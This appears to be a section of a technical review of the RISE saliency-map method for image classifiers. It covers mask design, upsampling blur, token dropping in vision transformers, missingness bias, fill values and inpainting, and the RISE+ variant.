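A method can use several cell sizes instead of one. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue in *MFPP* that RISE's square grid suits roughly rectangular objects but does badly with irregular shapes and with many tiny objects of the same class. They divide the picture into superpixels at five scales, with 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 fragments. Each mask hides a random selection of fragments from one scale, and the program averages all the masks as RISE does.

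Yang and colleagues tested the design with ResNet50 on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs with marked objects. Adding scales at first improved accuracy in the pointing game, but adding too many reduced it. Very small or very large fragments also reduced accuracy. They report that MFPP matches or beats earlier black-box methods. The full version uses 20,000 masks, two and a half times the largest number in the original RISE experiments, so their fast version, with 4,000, is a fairer comparison with RISE.

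Like LIME's superpixels, fragments that follow the outlines in a picture may not match the regions the model uses. They can also make a map look more precise than it is, because its values tend to change at those outlines. MFPP also needs new masks for every image, whereas RISE can reuse the same ones (*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, 2024).

Sakowicz's Voronoi cells, which ignore the picture's contents, helped most when the cells were large. In the test on 200 photographs, with a keep-probability of 0.5 and edges about as soft as RISE's, the results were:

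| Masks | Deletion | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| 16 square cells | 0.126 | 71.3% |
| 16 Voronoi cells | 0.109 | 75.9% |
| 25 square cells | 0.110 | 78.9% |
| 81 square cells | 0.093 | 85.9% |
| 81 Voronoi cells | 0.090 | 83.5% |

Using 25 squares instead of 16 improved deletion about as much as replacing the 16 squares with 16 irregular Voronoi cells, and it did better in the pointing game. On all 50,000 validation photographs, with 49 cells and ResNet50, Voronoi cells improved deletion from 0.099 to 0.092 and insertion from 0.658 to 0.666, but pointing game accuracy fell from 87.3% to 86.0%. These changes are small, and Voronoi masks take longer to make than square ones.

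Adaptive sampling starts with large regions and then concentrates on those that seem to matter. Vasu and Long (2020), in *Iterative and Adaptive Sampling with Spatial Attention for Black-Box Model Explanations*, first slide a 45-pixel window across the image in steps of 8 pixels. They keep the parts of the resulting map above a threshold, sample those again, and repeat for 25 rounds. The window can shrink from round to round to add detail. Vasu and Long report that the method matches or beats other black-box methods on images from MS-COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

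If the large window misses something, this approach may never examine it more closely. Vasu and Long also adjust the map with features from a second network, trained on ImageNet, which shift importance towards pixels that this network treats as related. This can make the map fit an object's outline better, but part of the map's shape then comes from a network the user wasn't trying to explain.

*MorphoSHAP* (2026) includes scale in the explanation by assigning importance to shapes of different types and sizes. Its explanations can therefore describe in words what kind of shape supported the prediction, as well as where it was. The contributions of every scale can still be added up at each pixel to make an ordinary saliency map.

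### Is there a rule for choosing the settings?

DIANNA's partial rule for the keep-probability is to choose the value at which the scores vary most, which requires no knowledge of the picture. In the earlier example, this would select 0.5 when one cell is enough and 0.8 when the model needs four. The map at 0.5 is somewhat noisier than it would be at a lower value, while 0.8 is close to the best choice. When different keep-probabilities reveal different features, as with the bull mastiff, the rule can't determine which answer the user wants.

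The same rule would not work for choosing the cell size. If the score equals the visible share of an object, larger cells always make the scores vary more, so the rule would lead to the coarsest grid available.

A user who knows how large the relevant features are can choose cells of about the same size. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* describes an 8 by 8 grid as close to ideal for its 64-pixel maps of silicon wafers, because each cell is about as wide as a defect, but it didn't test other grids on those wafer maps. With an unfamiliar photograph, the user can't choose the cell size this way, because the size of the features the model uses is part of what the saliency map is supposed to reveal.

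The remaining option is to try several settings, as Meijer and Bos recommend for the keep-probability. Judging by eye, they found grids of 2 by 2 and 4 by 4 too coarse, and those finer than 32 by 32 too noisy without extra masks. Between 8 by 8 and 16 by 16, the maps outlined details such as a bee's wings more precisely. They conclude that the best grid depends on the purpose of the explanation, and that telling similar classes apart requires finer grids.

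Testing every combination of three grids and three keep-probabilities, with 4,000 masks each, takes 36,000 runs of the model, or about a minute for ResNet50 at the speed Fel and colleagues measured. Making each map twice with different masks separates noise from the effect of the settings. If two maps with the same settings agree but differ from maps made with another grid or keep-probability, the settings are responsible, and more masks won't remove the difference. Innani and colleagues advise researchers who use RISE on tissue slides to report the number, size and spacing of their masks, which at least lets readers see which settings produced the map.

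## What does upsampling do to the map?

RISE enlarges each random grid by interpolation and uses the resulting mask both to dim the image and to weight the pixels in the average. As a result, the values in the map don't quite match the published definition of importance, and the map shows much less detail than 50,176 pixels could hold.

### The definition and the practice

RISE's definition of importance, the mean score when a pixel is visible, assumes masks of zeros and ones. Petsiuk and colleagues note that the masks are "no longer binary" after interpolation, but they keep the formula, which then computes

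S(λ) = E[f · M(λ)] / E[M(λ)]

This is a mean over all the masks, with each score weighted by the mask's value at the pixel. It matches the definition only if we ignore the upsampling and treat every pixel as either fully visible or fully hidden.

To see the difference, take a model that gives 0.9 when cell A is visible and 0.1 otherwise, and a pixel halfway between the centres of A and its neighbour B. With a keep-probability of 0.5, four cases are equally likely:

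| Visible cells | Mask value at the pixel | Score | Mask value × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| B only | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | | 1.40 |

RISE gives this pixel 1.40/2 = 0.7, while the definition gives 0.9 because it includes only the case where the pixel is fully visible. Debiased RISE has the same problem. It gives the pixel +0.4, though the score is 0.8 higher when the pixel is fully visible than when it is fully hidden.

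Averaging only the masks in which a pixel is fully visible, as the definition requires, would make the map worse. Most pixels are fully visible in only one mask out of 16, so the program would discard nearly all its data for those pixels. The map would also be less precise, because almost every pixel within a cell's width of A's centre can be fully visible only if A is. That whole area would get a value of 0.9, forming a flat square about 73 pixels wide. The weighted mean instead falls steadily from 0.9 at the centre of A to 0.5 at the centres of its neighbours. The drawback of soft masks is that a pixel's value in the map is no longer the mean score when that pixel is fully visible.

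### Where the smoothness comes from

For a single position of the window, the mask value at a pixel is a blend of grid cells, M(λ) = Σ wₖ(λ)Bₖ. The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so

S(λ) = E[f] + (1/p) Σ wₖ(λ) · Cov(f, Bₖ)

The model affects the pattern of this map only through 49 covariances, one for each cell. The weights wₖ(λ) come from the interpolation and are the same for any model. Along a row of pixels, a cell's weight falls linearly from 1 at its centre to 0 at the centres of the neighbouring cells, 36.6 pixels away on either side. We would get the same map by computing one value per cell and enlarging that 7 by 7 map with bilinear interpolation.

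RISE averages such maps over all the window positions, each with its own covariances. This blurs the result further. Suppose the score rises in proportion to the mask value at one single pixel. At any one position of the window, up to four cells share the credit for that pixel, and each cell's tent spreads its share over the surrounding area. Averaged over positions, the pixel becomes a rounded bump about 146 pixels wide at its base and 53 pixels wide at half its height. Only about four bumps of that half-height width fit across the image. (These figures let the window shift by one full cell. RISE's slightly smaller range changes them a little, depending on the pixel's location.)

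Now suppose the model uses two small features 20 pixels apart on the same row, such as a bird's eye and the base of its beak. Its score is 0.1 plus 0.4 times the mask value at each feature. The next table compares its exact map, at a keep-probability of 0.5, with the map for a model that uses only the point midway between them, with twice the weight:

| Distance from the midpoint, along the row | Two features | One feature at the midpoint |
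|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 0.661 | 0.678 |
| 10 pixels (the position of each of the two features) | 0.649 | 0.661 |
| 20 pixels | 0.616 | 0.620 |
| 40 pixels | 0.542 | 0.533 |
| 80 pixels | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The map for two features has a single peak between them, at a point the first model doesn't use. More masks would only make that false peak clearer. Two equally important features on the same row have to be about 49 pixels apart before the map begins to dip between them, and even then sampling noise can hide a shallow dip. Reversing the blur could sharpen the map, but it would also amplify the noise.

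### Dimmed is not hidden

Most pixels in a RISE mask are partly dimmed, and the average treats a pixel with a mask value of 0.4 as 40% visible. The model may still recognise what is there. Sakowicz tested this by dimming 50 random ImageNet photographs evenly, in steps of one percentage point, and recording how the classifier ranked the labelled class. The brightness needed was:

| Share of photographs | Labelled class in the top ten | Labelled class ranked first |
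|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23% | 40% |
| 95% | 30% | 59% |
| 100% | 85% | 91% |

40% of the original brightness was enough to put the labelled class first in nine photographs out of ten. In a standard RISE mask, about 59% of the pixels keep at least that much of their brightness, although the keep-probability is 50%, and about 72% keep at least 23%.

The comparison is rough because the test dimmed each whole photograph evenly, so the model still had all the context, whereas an object at 40% brightness surrounded by black may be harder to recognise. Even so, the keep-probability seems to understate how much of the picture the model can use. Sakowicz suggests that this usable area affects the map more than either the keep-probability or the blur alone. The usable area also depends on how the hidden cells are arranged, because a blur that lights up small, scattered gaps can leave the middle of a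 large hidden cluster black.

Partial dimming reduces the map's contrast. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 whenever the mask value at one small feature is at least 0.4, and 0.1 otherwise. With hard-edged masks, the feature gets 0.9 and an irrelevant region gets 0.5. With soft masks, the feature gets 0.80, because the model recognises it in many masks that RISE counts as showing it only partly. The irrelevant region rises to 0.57, because the model recognises the feature more often. The contrast drops from 0.40 to 0.23.

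In their deletion metric, Petsiuk and colleagues remove pixels by setting them to a constant value instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can usually fill in the details of a small blurred region from its surroundings and from what the blur leaves behind. The half-lit areas of a RISE mask similarly leave information that a classifier can use.

The effect of a mask value between 0 and 1 depends on whether the program applies the mask before or after preprocessing. Suppose zero stands for an average brightness of 120 after preprocessing, and a pixel of 200 has a mask value of 0.5. Masking after preprocessing, as in the formula in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, changes the pixel to 160 and fades the picture towards grey. Masking before preprocessing changes it to 100 and darkens the picture, so Sakowicz's brightness figures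 may not apply to both methods.

### Separating the blur from the cells

The blur from RISE's interpolation is almost exactly proportional to the width of the grid cells. Sakowicz measured this by finding the Gaussian blur that best imitates the interpolation for each grid size. The best strength was 15 for a 4 by 4 grid, 12 for 5 by 5, 9 for 7 by 7 and 7 for 9 by 9.

VRISE, Sakowicz's variant with irregular cells, has a separate setting for the blur. The two-photograph search described earlier tried seven strengths, from 0.1 (practically none) to 18, in combination with the other settings. The standard deviations show how much the deletion and insertion results varied with each setting:

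| Setting | Photograph with one object | Photograph with several objects |
|---|---|---|
| Blur strength | 0.018 | 0.083 |
| Number of cells | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Keep-probability | 0.025 | 0.048 |

Moderate blur gave the best maps. Almost no blur lowered map quality and made repeated maps less alike, while strong blur consistently reduced accuracy in the pointing game. Blur mattered most in the photograph with several objects, where too much of it merges neighbouring features. Sakowicz was surprised that being able to adjust the blur, a side effect of the new design, improved the maps far more than the irregular cells did.

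The best results came from weaker blur than RISE would use with the same number of cells. The best amount of blur also depended on the keep-probability. On the insertion metric, weak blur did slightly worse when few cells were visible and much better when many were. These findings are tentative because they rest on only two photographs. Sakowicz also did not test square cells with adjustable blur, a test that would show directly how much RISE could gain from changing its blur.

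The search also supports the suspicion that finer grids help RISE partly because their masks are sharper. RISE's deletion scores improved as its grid became finer. VRISE's scores got worse with more cells when Sakowicz averaged them over the same range of blur strengths for every number of cells, but they improved when he kept only the results whose blur matched RISE's.

Strong blur can also make a map look more trustworthy than it is. It made maps from repeated runs more alike but worsened their results on deletion, insertion and the pointing game. Agreement between two runs is a good test of sampling noise, but not of whether the masks are too blurred to locate anything.

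### Hard-edged masks

A user might leave out the blur to preserve more detail. *Source code for vision_explanation_methods.explanations.drise*, which implements the object-detection version of RISE, does this with nearest-neighbour enlargement. Each pixel takes the value of the nearest cell, so it is always either fully visible or fully hidden. According to a comment in the code, the interpolation mode "makes a BIG difference for occlusion maps", but the comment includes no measurements.

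With hard-edged masks, every mask value is 0 or 1, so the practice matches the definition. Hard edges also smooth the map less. With random shifts, a single important pixel becomes a tent-shaped peak 37 pixels wide at half its height, compared with 53 for soft masks, and two features on the same row begin to separate when they are about 37 pixels apart instead of 49. The two features 20 pixels apart still merge, this time into a flat ridge.

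Masks with sharp-edged cells add straight edges and corners that were never in the photograph. Classifiers respond to contours, so Petsiuk and colleagues worried that an oval patch could be mistaken for a balloon. A visible square of a brown dog might similarly resemble a box or a picture frame. If such a shape changes the classifier's score, RISE attributes the change to the pixels visible in that mask. Randomly shifting the masks spreads this error out, but some of it will remain if a cell's outline looks like an object only when certain textures fill it.

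Soft edges don't remove every artefact. Innani and colleagues warn that blacking out part of a tissue slide, or covering it with a solid colour, creates something that isn't tissue and distorts the attribution. Blurring the edge of the covered area wouldn't make the rest of it look any more like tissue.

### The edges of the picture

Interpolation blends the cells on either side of a pixel, but the outermost 18 pixels of the enlarged grid have a cell centre on only one side. General-purpose resizing functions usually fill in the missing side by repeating the edge cell, so the mask keeps that cell's value near the border instead of fading.

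The expected mask value is still p, but individual values vary more because there is less blending. With the standard settings, the image's outermost row falls in this strip in slightly more than half of the masks. If the score is nearly constant, the map's random error is about 15% larger along an edge than in the middle, and about a third larger in a corner. A faint hot spot in a corner is therefore more likely to be noise than an equally faint one in the middle.

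Facebook's TorchRay library avoids this by mirroring the grid, but pixels at equal distances on either side of the edge cell's centre then get identical mask values. With a shift of zero, for example, the top row of the image has the same mask values as the row 36 pixels below it, so a feature in the lower row adds as much importance to the top row as to its own. Other shifts pair the top row with different rows, which blurs this reflection but doesn't remove it. Drawing an extra ring of independent random cells around the grid, and cropping most of it away, would avoid both problems.

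Sakowicz found another flaw in the enlargement step. PyTorch's resizing function shifted the masks diagonally relative to masks drawn at full size. He corrected this by copying the grid's last row and column before enlarging it. Without the correction, his comparison favoured too strong a blur, which partly hid the misalignment. The shift shouldn't displace a RISE map, because the program averages the same enlarged masks that it applied to the image. It would matter if someone averaged the small grids and enlarged only the result.

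### Masks and patches in vision transformers

Soft masks are poorly suited to vision transformers. A standard vision transformer cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. RISE's cells are about 2.3 patches wide and their borders can fall anywhere, so many patches contain a gradient from light to dark. Only about 3% of patches, or roughly six in each mask, are completely black.

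A black patch still produces a token. *LibraGrad* (2024) argues for removing patches altogether because a transformer might use such a patch as a scratchpad for its internal calculations whatever the patch looks like, so hiding the pixels would not prevent this.

Transformers can accept any number of tokens, so a program can leave some out instead. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes a program that converts the whole image into tokens, attaches their positions, and then drops the unwanted tokens before the layers that compare tokens with one another. The model still receives the original position of each remaining patch. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) uses the same operation to find the patches a diagnosis depends on, discarding important tokens one after another until the prediction changes. In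 one example, the score for the presence of a polyp fell to 0.44.

Englebert, Stassin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, combined token dropping with an average much like RISE's. Transformer Input Sampling (TIS) works as follows:

1. Run the full image through the model and collect the activations of every token in every layer.
2. Group similar patterns of activation into 1,024 clusters. The average pattern of each cluster gives one number per token.
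3. For each cluster, keep the 98 tokens with the highest numbers and drop the other 98. This is the mask.
4. Run the model on the remaining tokens and record the class's score.
5. For each token, add up the scores of the masks that kept it and divide by the number of those masks.
6. Enlarge the resulting 14 by 14 map to the size of the image.

Because TIS either keeps a token or drops it, a token's value is exactly the mean score over the masks that include it, as in RISE's definition. Dividing by the number of masks that include each token also prevents tokens from gaining importance just because they appear in more masks. The final map is smooth only because TIS interpolates it after the model has finished scoring.

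Englebert and colleagues compared TIS with RISE, using 4,000 masks for RISE, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and two transformers, ViT and DeiT. The pointing game left out photographs in which the object's box covered more than half the image. With the mean as the fill value for deletion and insertion, the results were:

| Network | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
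|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | TIS | 0.10 | 0.52 | 82.3% |
| ViT | RISE | 0.16 | 0.46 | 75.3% |
| DeiT | TIS | 0.15 | 0.57 | 82.5% |
| DeiT | RISE | 0.25 | 0.55 | 76.6% |

TIS did better on every measure in the table, with about a quarter as many masks. Each run is also faster because the model processes only half the tokens. But TIS chooses its masks from the model's activations, whereas RISE draws them at random, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from dropping tokens. RISE's maps changed far less when Englebert and colleagues altered the photographs very slightly. Its score for this change was about 0.01 on both networks, the lowest of the 11 methods, while TIS scored about 0.16. One likely reason is that RISE's masks don't depend on the photograph, while TIS builds new ones from each photograph's activations.

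A fairer test would drop tokens at random. In a 7 by 7 grid of 32-pixel cells, each cell would cover exactly four patches, and the program could shift the grid by one patch at a time. This would keep RISE's random sampling and remove the soft edges, but it requires access to the model after it has created the tokens, so the method would no longer be black-box. Anyone who can only submit images to the model would still have to replace the hidden pixels with something. The method would also need changes for transformers that merge patches as they process the image, such as Swin, to which TIS doesn't directly apply either.

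## What happens when masked images look like nothing the model was trained on?

A photograph with half its area blacked out is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike the data the model was trained on. Hiding a region removes information but also adds a dark shape, and both can change the model's score. RISE cannot separate these effects. It adds each score to the pixels that the mask left visible, so a pixel can look important simply because hiding it makes the image unlike the training data.

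*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* illustrates the problem by testing ResNet50 on a photograph of a freight car. The probability of "freight car" fell from 0.832 to 0.391 when a grey patch covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when grey covered the background and left the car in view. The grey itself seems to have caused part of these drops, because filling the same areas with realistic generated content lowered the probability less. Attributing the drops entirely to the hidden content would suggest that the background matters more than the car.

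To see what this does to a RISE map, take an image made of two cells, one with the object and one with the background. Suppose that the model needs only the object, but that an object surrounded by black looks to it like something else:

| Visible cells | Score if black has no effect of its own | Score if a black background misleads the model |
|---|---|---|
| Object and background | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Object only | 0.9 | 0.3 |
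| Background only | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With a keep-probability of 0.5, debiased RISE gives the object 0.8 and the background 0 in the first case, and the object 0.5 and the background 0.3 in the second. More masks would only make the 0.3 more precise. A model that actually relied on the background could produce the same four scores, so we can't tell from the map which kind of model produced it.

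### Crossword puzzles and mazes

This distortion is usually called missingness bias. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* measured it by removing 16-by-16-pixel patches, a few at a time, from 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The researchers painted the patches black for ResNet50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

With half the patches black, ResNet50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". ImageNet's classes are about equally common in the validation set, so no class should dominate. The transformer's predictions stayed spread across the classes. ResNet50's predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least salient patches first, which should have had little effect. With a quarter of the picture black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the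 original ones. The network seems to have been classifying the mask, since "crossword puzzle" is a fairly sensible description of a picture full of black squares.

Another test used 21,634 photographs containing people from MS-COCO. The researchers masked the people, except where they overlapped another object's bounding box, and checked whether the model still predicted the same other objects. Masking changed ResNet50's predictions more than the transformer's. Some change is reasonable, since a person makes a nearby bicycle more likely, but the same people were masked for both models, so the loss of that context alone doesn't explain the difference.

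These tests changed both the type of network and the method of removing patches, so they can't show how much each one mattered. A further experiment painted patches black for the transformer too. The transformer still had much less missingness bias than ResNet50, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the network itself, and RISE users get that benefit when the model is a transformer, even if they can only submit ordinary images.

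RISE's masks have cells about 37 pixels wide with soft edges, so they look less like a crossword than the masks in these experiments. Larger cells alone don't solve the problem, because missingness bias appeared at every patch size from 14 to 56 pixels, though it was weaker for very large patches. The experiments don't show how much soft edges help. They also mostly track the model's top answer, whereas RISE uses the probability of one class, which can fall a lot before the top answer changes.

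### Newer tests on transformers

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that a vision transformer can discard tokens without any missingness bias. This goes further than the earlier measurements, which show a large reduction in the bias. A transformer trained on complete images was not trained on inputs with half the usual number of tokens.

Black patches can also distort a transformer's predictions. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested ViT-B16, a larger vision transformer, after fine-tuning it on brain scans, chest X-rays and images of breast tissue. On the brain scans, black patches biased its predictions towards "healthy". In one example, it correctly detected a tumour in the full scan, but its prediction changed when patches elsewhere were blacked out, even though the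 tumour was still visible.

They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and unmasked images:

bias = Σ q(c) · ln(q(c) / p(c))

Here q(c) is the share of masked images that the model assigns to class c, and p(c) is the same share for unmasked images. The bias is zero if the shares match for every class. If the model classifies half of the unmasked scans as healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

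Some of that shift could be justified, because a model should be less likely to predict a tumour when the tumour is hidden. Sridhar and colleagues therefore also avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be, and the shift towards "healthy" persisted. In a RISE map for "tumour", an effect like this would make harmless tissue look like evidence of a tumour, because hiding that tissue would lower the tumour score.

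### When zero means average colour

Most of these experiments used black patches, but the original RISE experiments filled hidden areas with the average colour of the training images, according to *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*. Petsiuk and colleagues applied the mask after preprocessing, which subtracts that colour, so the network received the same input as it would from preprocessing this picture:

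M · x + (1 − M) · μ

Here x is the original picture, M is the mask and μ is the average colour. For ImageNet, μ is a slightly warm grey, with red, green and blue values of about 124, 116 and 104 out of 255. Many programs also divide by the standard deviation of the colours, but a hidden pixel's zero stays zero. A program can use any other fill value by replacing μ in the formula before preprocessing.

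Masking with average grey instead of black doesn't avoid missingness bias. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* repeated its tests with the average colour, one random colour per image, and a random colour for every pixel. The results closely matched those for black.

*Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* applied RISE to ResNet50 with five fill values: black, mid-grey, white, the average colour and a blurred copy of the photograph. Each map used 16,384 masks. In one photograph, the number of people the map highlighted varied with the fill value. In another, the highlight moved between a bird's left wing and its feet. The researchers conclude that RISE depends heavily on the fill value.

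Their evidence is four photographs presented as cases where the fill value changed the map, so it shows that large changes happen but not how often. They ruled out sampling noise as the main cause by excluding any photograph whose maps from independent sets of masks disagreed too much. In a separate check with 32,768 masks and the average colour as the fill, only 389 of 1,000 random photographs passed this filter.

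*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* ran a larger test on LIME. It made explanations with eight fill colours, from black and white to pure red, green and blue, and compared the most important patches for every pair of colours over 10,000 photographs. With ResNet50, explanations of the same photograph agreed hardly more than random ones did. RISE may be less sensitive to the fill colour, because its soft grey masking is less harsh than pure colours and hard-edged patches. A user can check this for a particular photograph by recomputing the map with the same masks and two or three fill values. Regions that stay important under all of them are safer to interpret, though every version still contains the outlines of the masks.

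### How well does each fill value hide an object?

A good fill value has to remove the information in the hidden region without adding anything misleading. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* tested the removal on 1,000 photographs of birds. A segmentation network traced each bird, a program filled in the traced area, and the classifier Inception-v3 then tried to name the species:

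| Bird replaced with | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated content | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blur leaves the most information behind. Generated content removes more than grey does, probably because a grey patch shaped like a bird still shows the bird's outline. Noise did best, but it is also the least natural fill, and this test can't distinguish a classifier that lacks information from one that noise has confused. The original objection therefore still applies, and the table doesn't settle which fill value is best for RISE.

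RISE has an advantage here over methods that hide regions along their outlines. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) point out in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* that the shape of a mask can carry information about the class. RISE draws its grid at random, independently of the image, so the cells don't trace the bird, although a partly hidden bird can still show some of its outline.

A more basic problem with blur, which Covert and colleagues note, is that a blurred region still depends on the pixels it is meant to hide. They also note that blurring fails to remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* reports that the target class still had an average probability of 0.32 across 2,000 photographs that were blurred entirely. If the model can recognise an object through the blur, blurring it barely changes the score,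 and RISE underestimates its importance.

The strength of the blur is therefore critical, but blurs with the same nominal strength can have different effects. That average of 0.32 came from a Gaussian blur of strength 10, while *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* chose the same nominal strength because it brought the probability close to zero. Differences in the photographs or the software may explain the discrepancy. For example, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* cut off its blur of strength 10 after 10 pixels on each side, which makes it only about half as strong as the full blur. With that blur, ResNet50 still had missingness bias, though less than with a plain colour.

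### Filling the gaps with generated content

A generative model can fill a hidden region with something that might plausibly have been there. This is known as inpainting. Covert and colleagues give the ideal version as an average over every possible completion:

F(visible part) = E[f(X) | visible part]

The ideal score for a masked image is the model's average score over all complete images that agree with the visible part, with likelier images counting for more. Suppose a dog's head is hidden, and the rest of the picture suggests a bull mastiff with probability 0.7 and a pug with probability 0.3. If the model gives "bull mastiff" a score of 0.9 when the head is filled in as a bull mastiff's and 0.2 when it is filled in as a pug's, the ideal score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Covert and colleagues argue that this is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the rules of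 probability.

RISE would need only one randomly drawn completion per mask to give the correct map on average, because it already averages over thousands of masks. But the completions must be drawn in proportion to how likely they are. An inpainter that always draws the most likely head would give 0.9 in this example instead of 0.69.

Chang and colleagues were among the first to use an inpainter in this way. Their method, FIDO-CA, searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the classification while an inpainter called DeepFill fills in the rest. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* reports that FIDO-CA did worse than most methods without an inpainter, and attributes this to DeepFill's training. DeepFill had learned to replace an object with background, but when given only a bird, it filled the background with feathers and beaks.

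The same study added DeepFill to three other methods: the sliding square, LIME, and a method that searches for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse. It reports that the resulting maps were at least as accurate as the originals and less sensitive to the methods' settings. It did not test RISE, whose masks would be difficult for DeepFill because they hide random parts of the object and the background together. DeepFill would often have to fill in background from visible fragments of the object.

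Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, replaced DeepFill with LaMa, a newer inpainter, in a version of LIME they call LILI. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a classifier's internal features on altered and real photographs; lower scores are better. LaMa scored 6.7, and LIME's default of painting each region its own average colour scored 30.5. DeepFill scored 56.5, so by this measure its images were less realistic than the flat-coloured ones.

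The distance is a flawed measure here because a fill that perfectly restored the original photograph would get an ideal score while hiding nothing. Lindl and colleagues found a similar case in a photograph of three rose hips. The mask missed a thin strip around their edges, and LaMa used the leftover edges to draw the rose hips back in. Extending the mask by a few pixels removed them. This remedy doesn't suit RISE, because its masks often leave part of an object visible by design.

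LILI did better than LIME at finding small areas that the classifier could still recognise when shown alone. It averaged −1.82 over 100 photographs, compared with −1.63 for LIME, on a score that falls when the area is smaller or the classifier's probability is higher. The difference is equivalent to an area 17% smaller at the same probability. LILI scored −1.82 with the best of four mask extensions and −1.69 with the largest. Its explanations also varied slightly more from run to run than LIME's.

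An explanation took about 12 seconds with LILI and 4 with LIME. If the extra 8 seconds come from 1,000 fills, the usual number for LIME, then 8,000 fills for a RISE map would add about a minute.

The main objection to generative filling is that the generator adds its own evidence. Qiu and colleagues doubt that an explanation is reasonable if the method replaces features with synthetic content instead of removing them. Suppose a generator has learned that harbours contain boats. When a mask hides the boat, the generator may draw another one, which keeps the score for "boat" high, so RISE assigns little importance to the original boat. The map then reflects the behaviour of both the generator and the classifier.

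How well a generator can fill in a masked image depends heavily on how much is missing. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a much more powerful generator, to repaint the most important patches so that the image suggests the classifier's second-choice class. It repaints at most half of the image, because beyond that the generator often adds another object instead. A standard RISE mask hides half of the image on average, so many masks would exceed this limit. A generator working without a target class might add fewer objects, but it would still have to invent half of each image on average.

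### RISE+

Qiu and colleagues leave the masked images as they are and give less weight to the strange ones. RISE+ works as follows:

1. Train a second network, built on ResNet50, to recognise both the class of an image and how well the image fits the training data.
2. For any image P, compute the cosine similarity between the network's internal features and the typical direction of each class. Call the highest similarity h(P).
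3. Compute h for the original photograph and for a version with every pixel hidden. These set the top and bottom of the scale.
4. Give each masked image an inlier score s between 0 and 1, according to where it falls on that scale.
5. Multiply each mask by its class score and its inlier score, and add up the results.

The inlier score is

s(P) = (h(P) − h(hidden)) / (h(original) − h(hidden))

and any result below 0 or above 1 becomes 0 or 1. The map is

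S⁺(λ) = Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · sᵢ · Mᵢ(λ)

Suppose h is 0.8 for the original image and 0.2 for the fully hidden version. A masked image with h = 0.5 gets an inlier score of 0.5, and one with h = 0.3 gets 0.17. If the model gives both images a probability of 0.6, their masks get weights of 0.30 and 0.10 instead of 0.60 each. Qiu and colleagues interpret each weight, the model's probability times the inlier score, as the probability that the masked image belongs to both the class and the training distribution. Weighting the masks this way avoids having to choose a cut-off for discarding images.

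The second network takes a lot of computation to train. Training took 68 minutes on four graphics processors for PASCAL VOC and 144 hours for ImageNet, though the same network can then be used for every photograph. It also requires a suitable training set, which someone who only has access to a commercial model may not have.

A more serious problem is that the inlier score is high when an image resembles at least one class. A masked image that shows the object will therefore usually score higher than one that shows only grass, even if the grass looks natural, so the score works partly as an object detector. If the classifier gives every masked image nearly the same score, the RISE+ map shows little except which pixels helped the second network recognise something.

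This makes one of the method's best results harder to interpret. For the degraded maps that resembled the average mask, RISE+ raised pointing-game accuracy from 79% to 95% on ImageNet and from 53% to 93% on VOC, both with ResNet50. The scores barely varied in those cases, so much of the improvement may have come from the second network finding the object. Centring the scores would have been a useful comparison, because it removes the average mask without adding another network.

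### Better only on its own metric

Qiu and colleagues also changed the deletion metric. Deletion+ multiplies the probability at each step by the inlier score of the partly deleted image before measuring the area under the curve. Lower is better for both metrics:

| Dataset and model | Deletion, RISE | Deletion, RISE+ | Deletion+, RISE | Deletion+, RISE+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.075 | 0.070 |
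| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.073 | 0.069 |
| VOC, ResNet50 | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.120 | 0.083 |
| VOC, VGG16 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.072 | 0.059 |

On plain deletion, RISE+ was slightly better on ImageNet, by 3% and 1%, but worse on VOC, by 13% and 29%. On VOC it was better only on Deletion+. Applying the same correction to the sliding square made plain deletion on VOC worse by 37% and 62%. These results don't fit the researchers' summary that their versions do at least as well as the originals.

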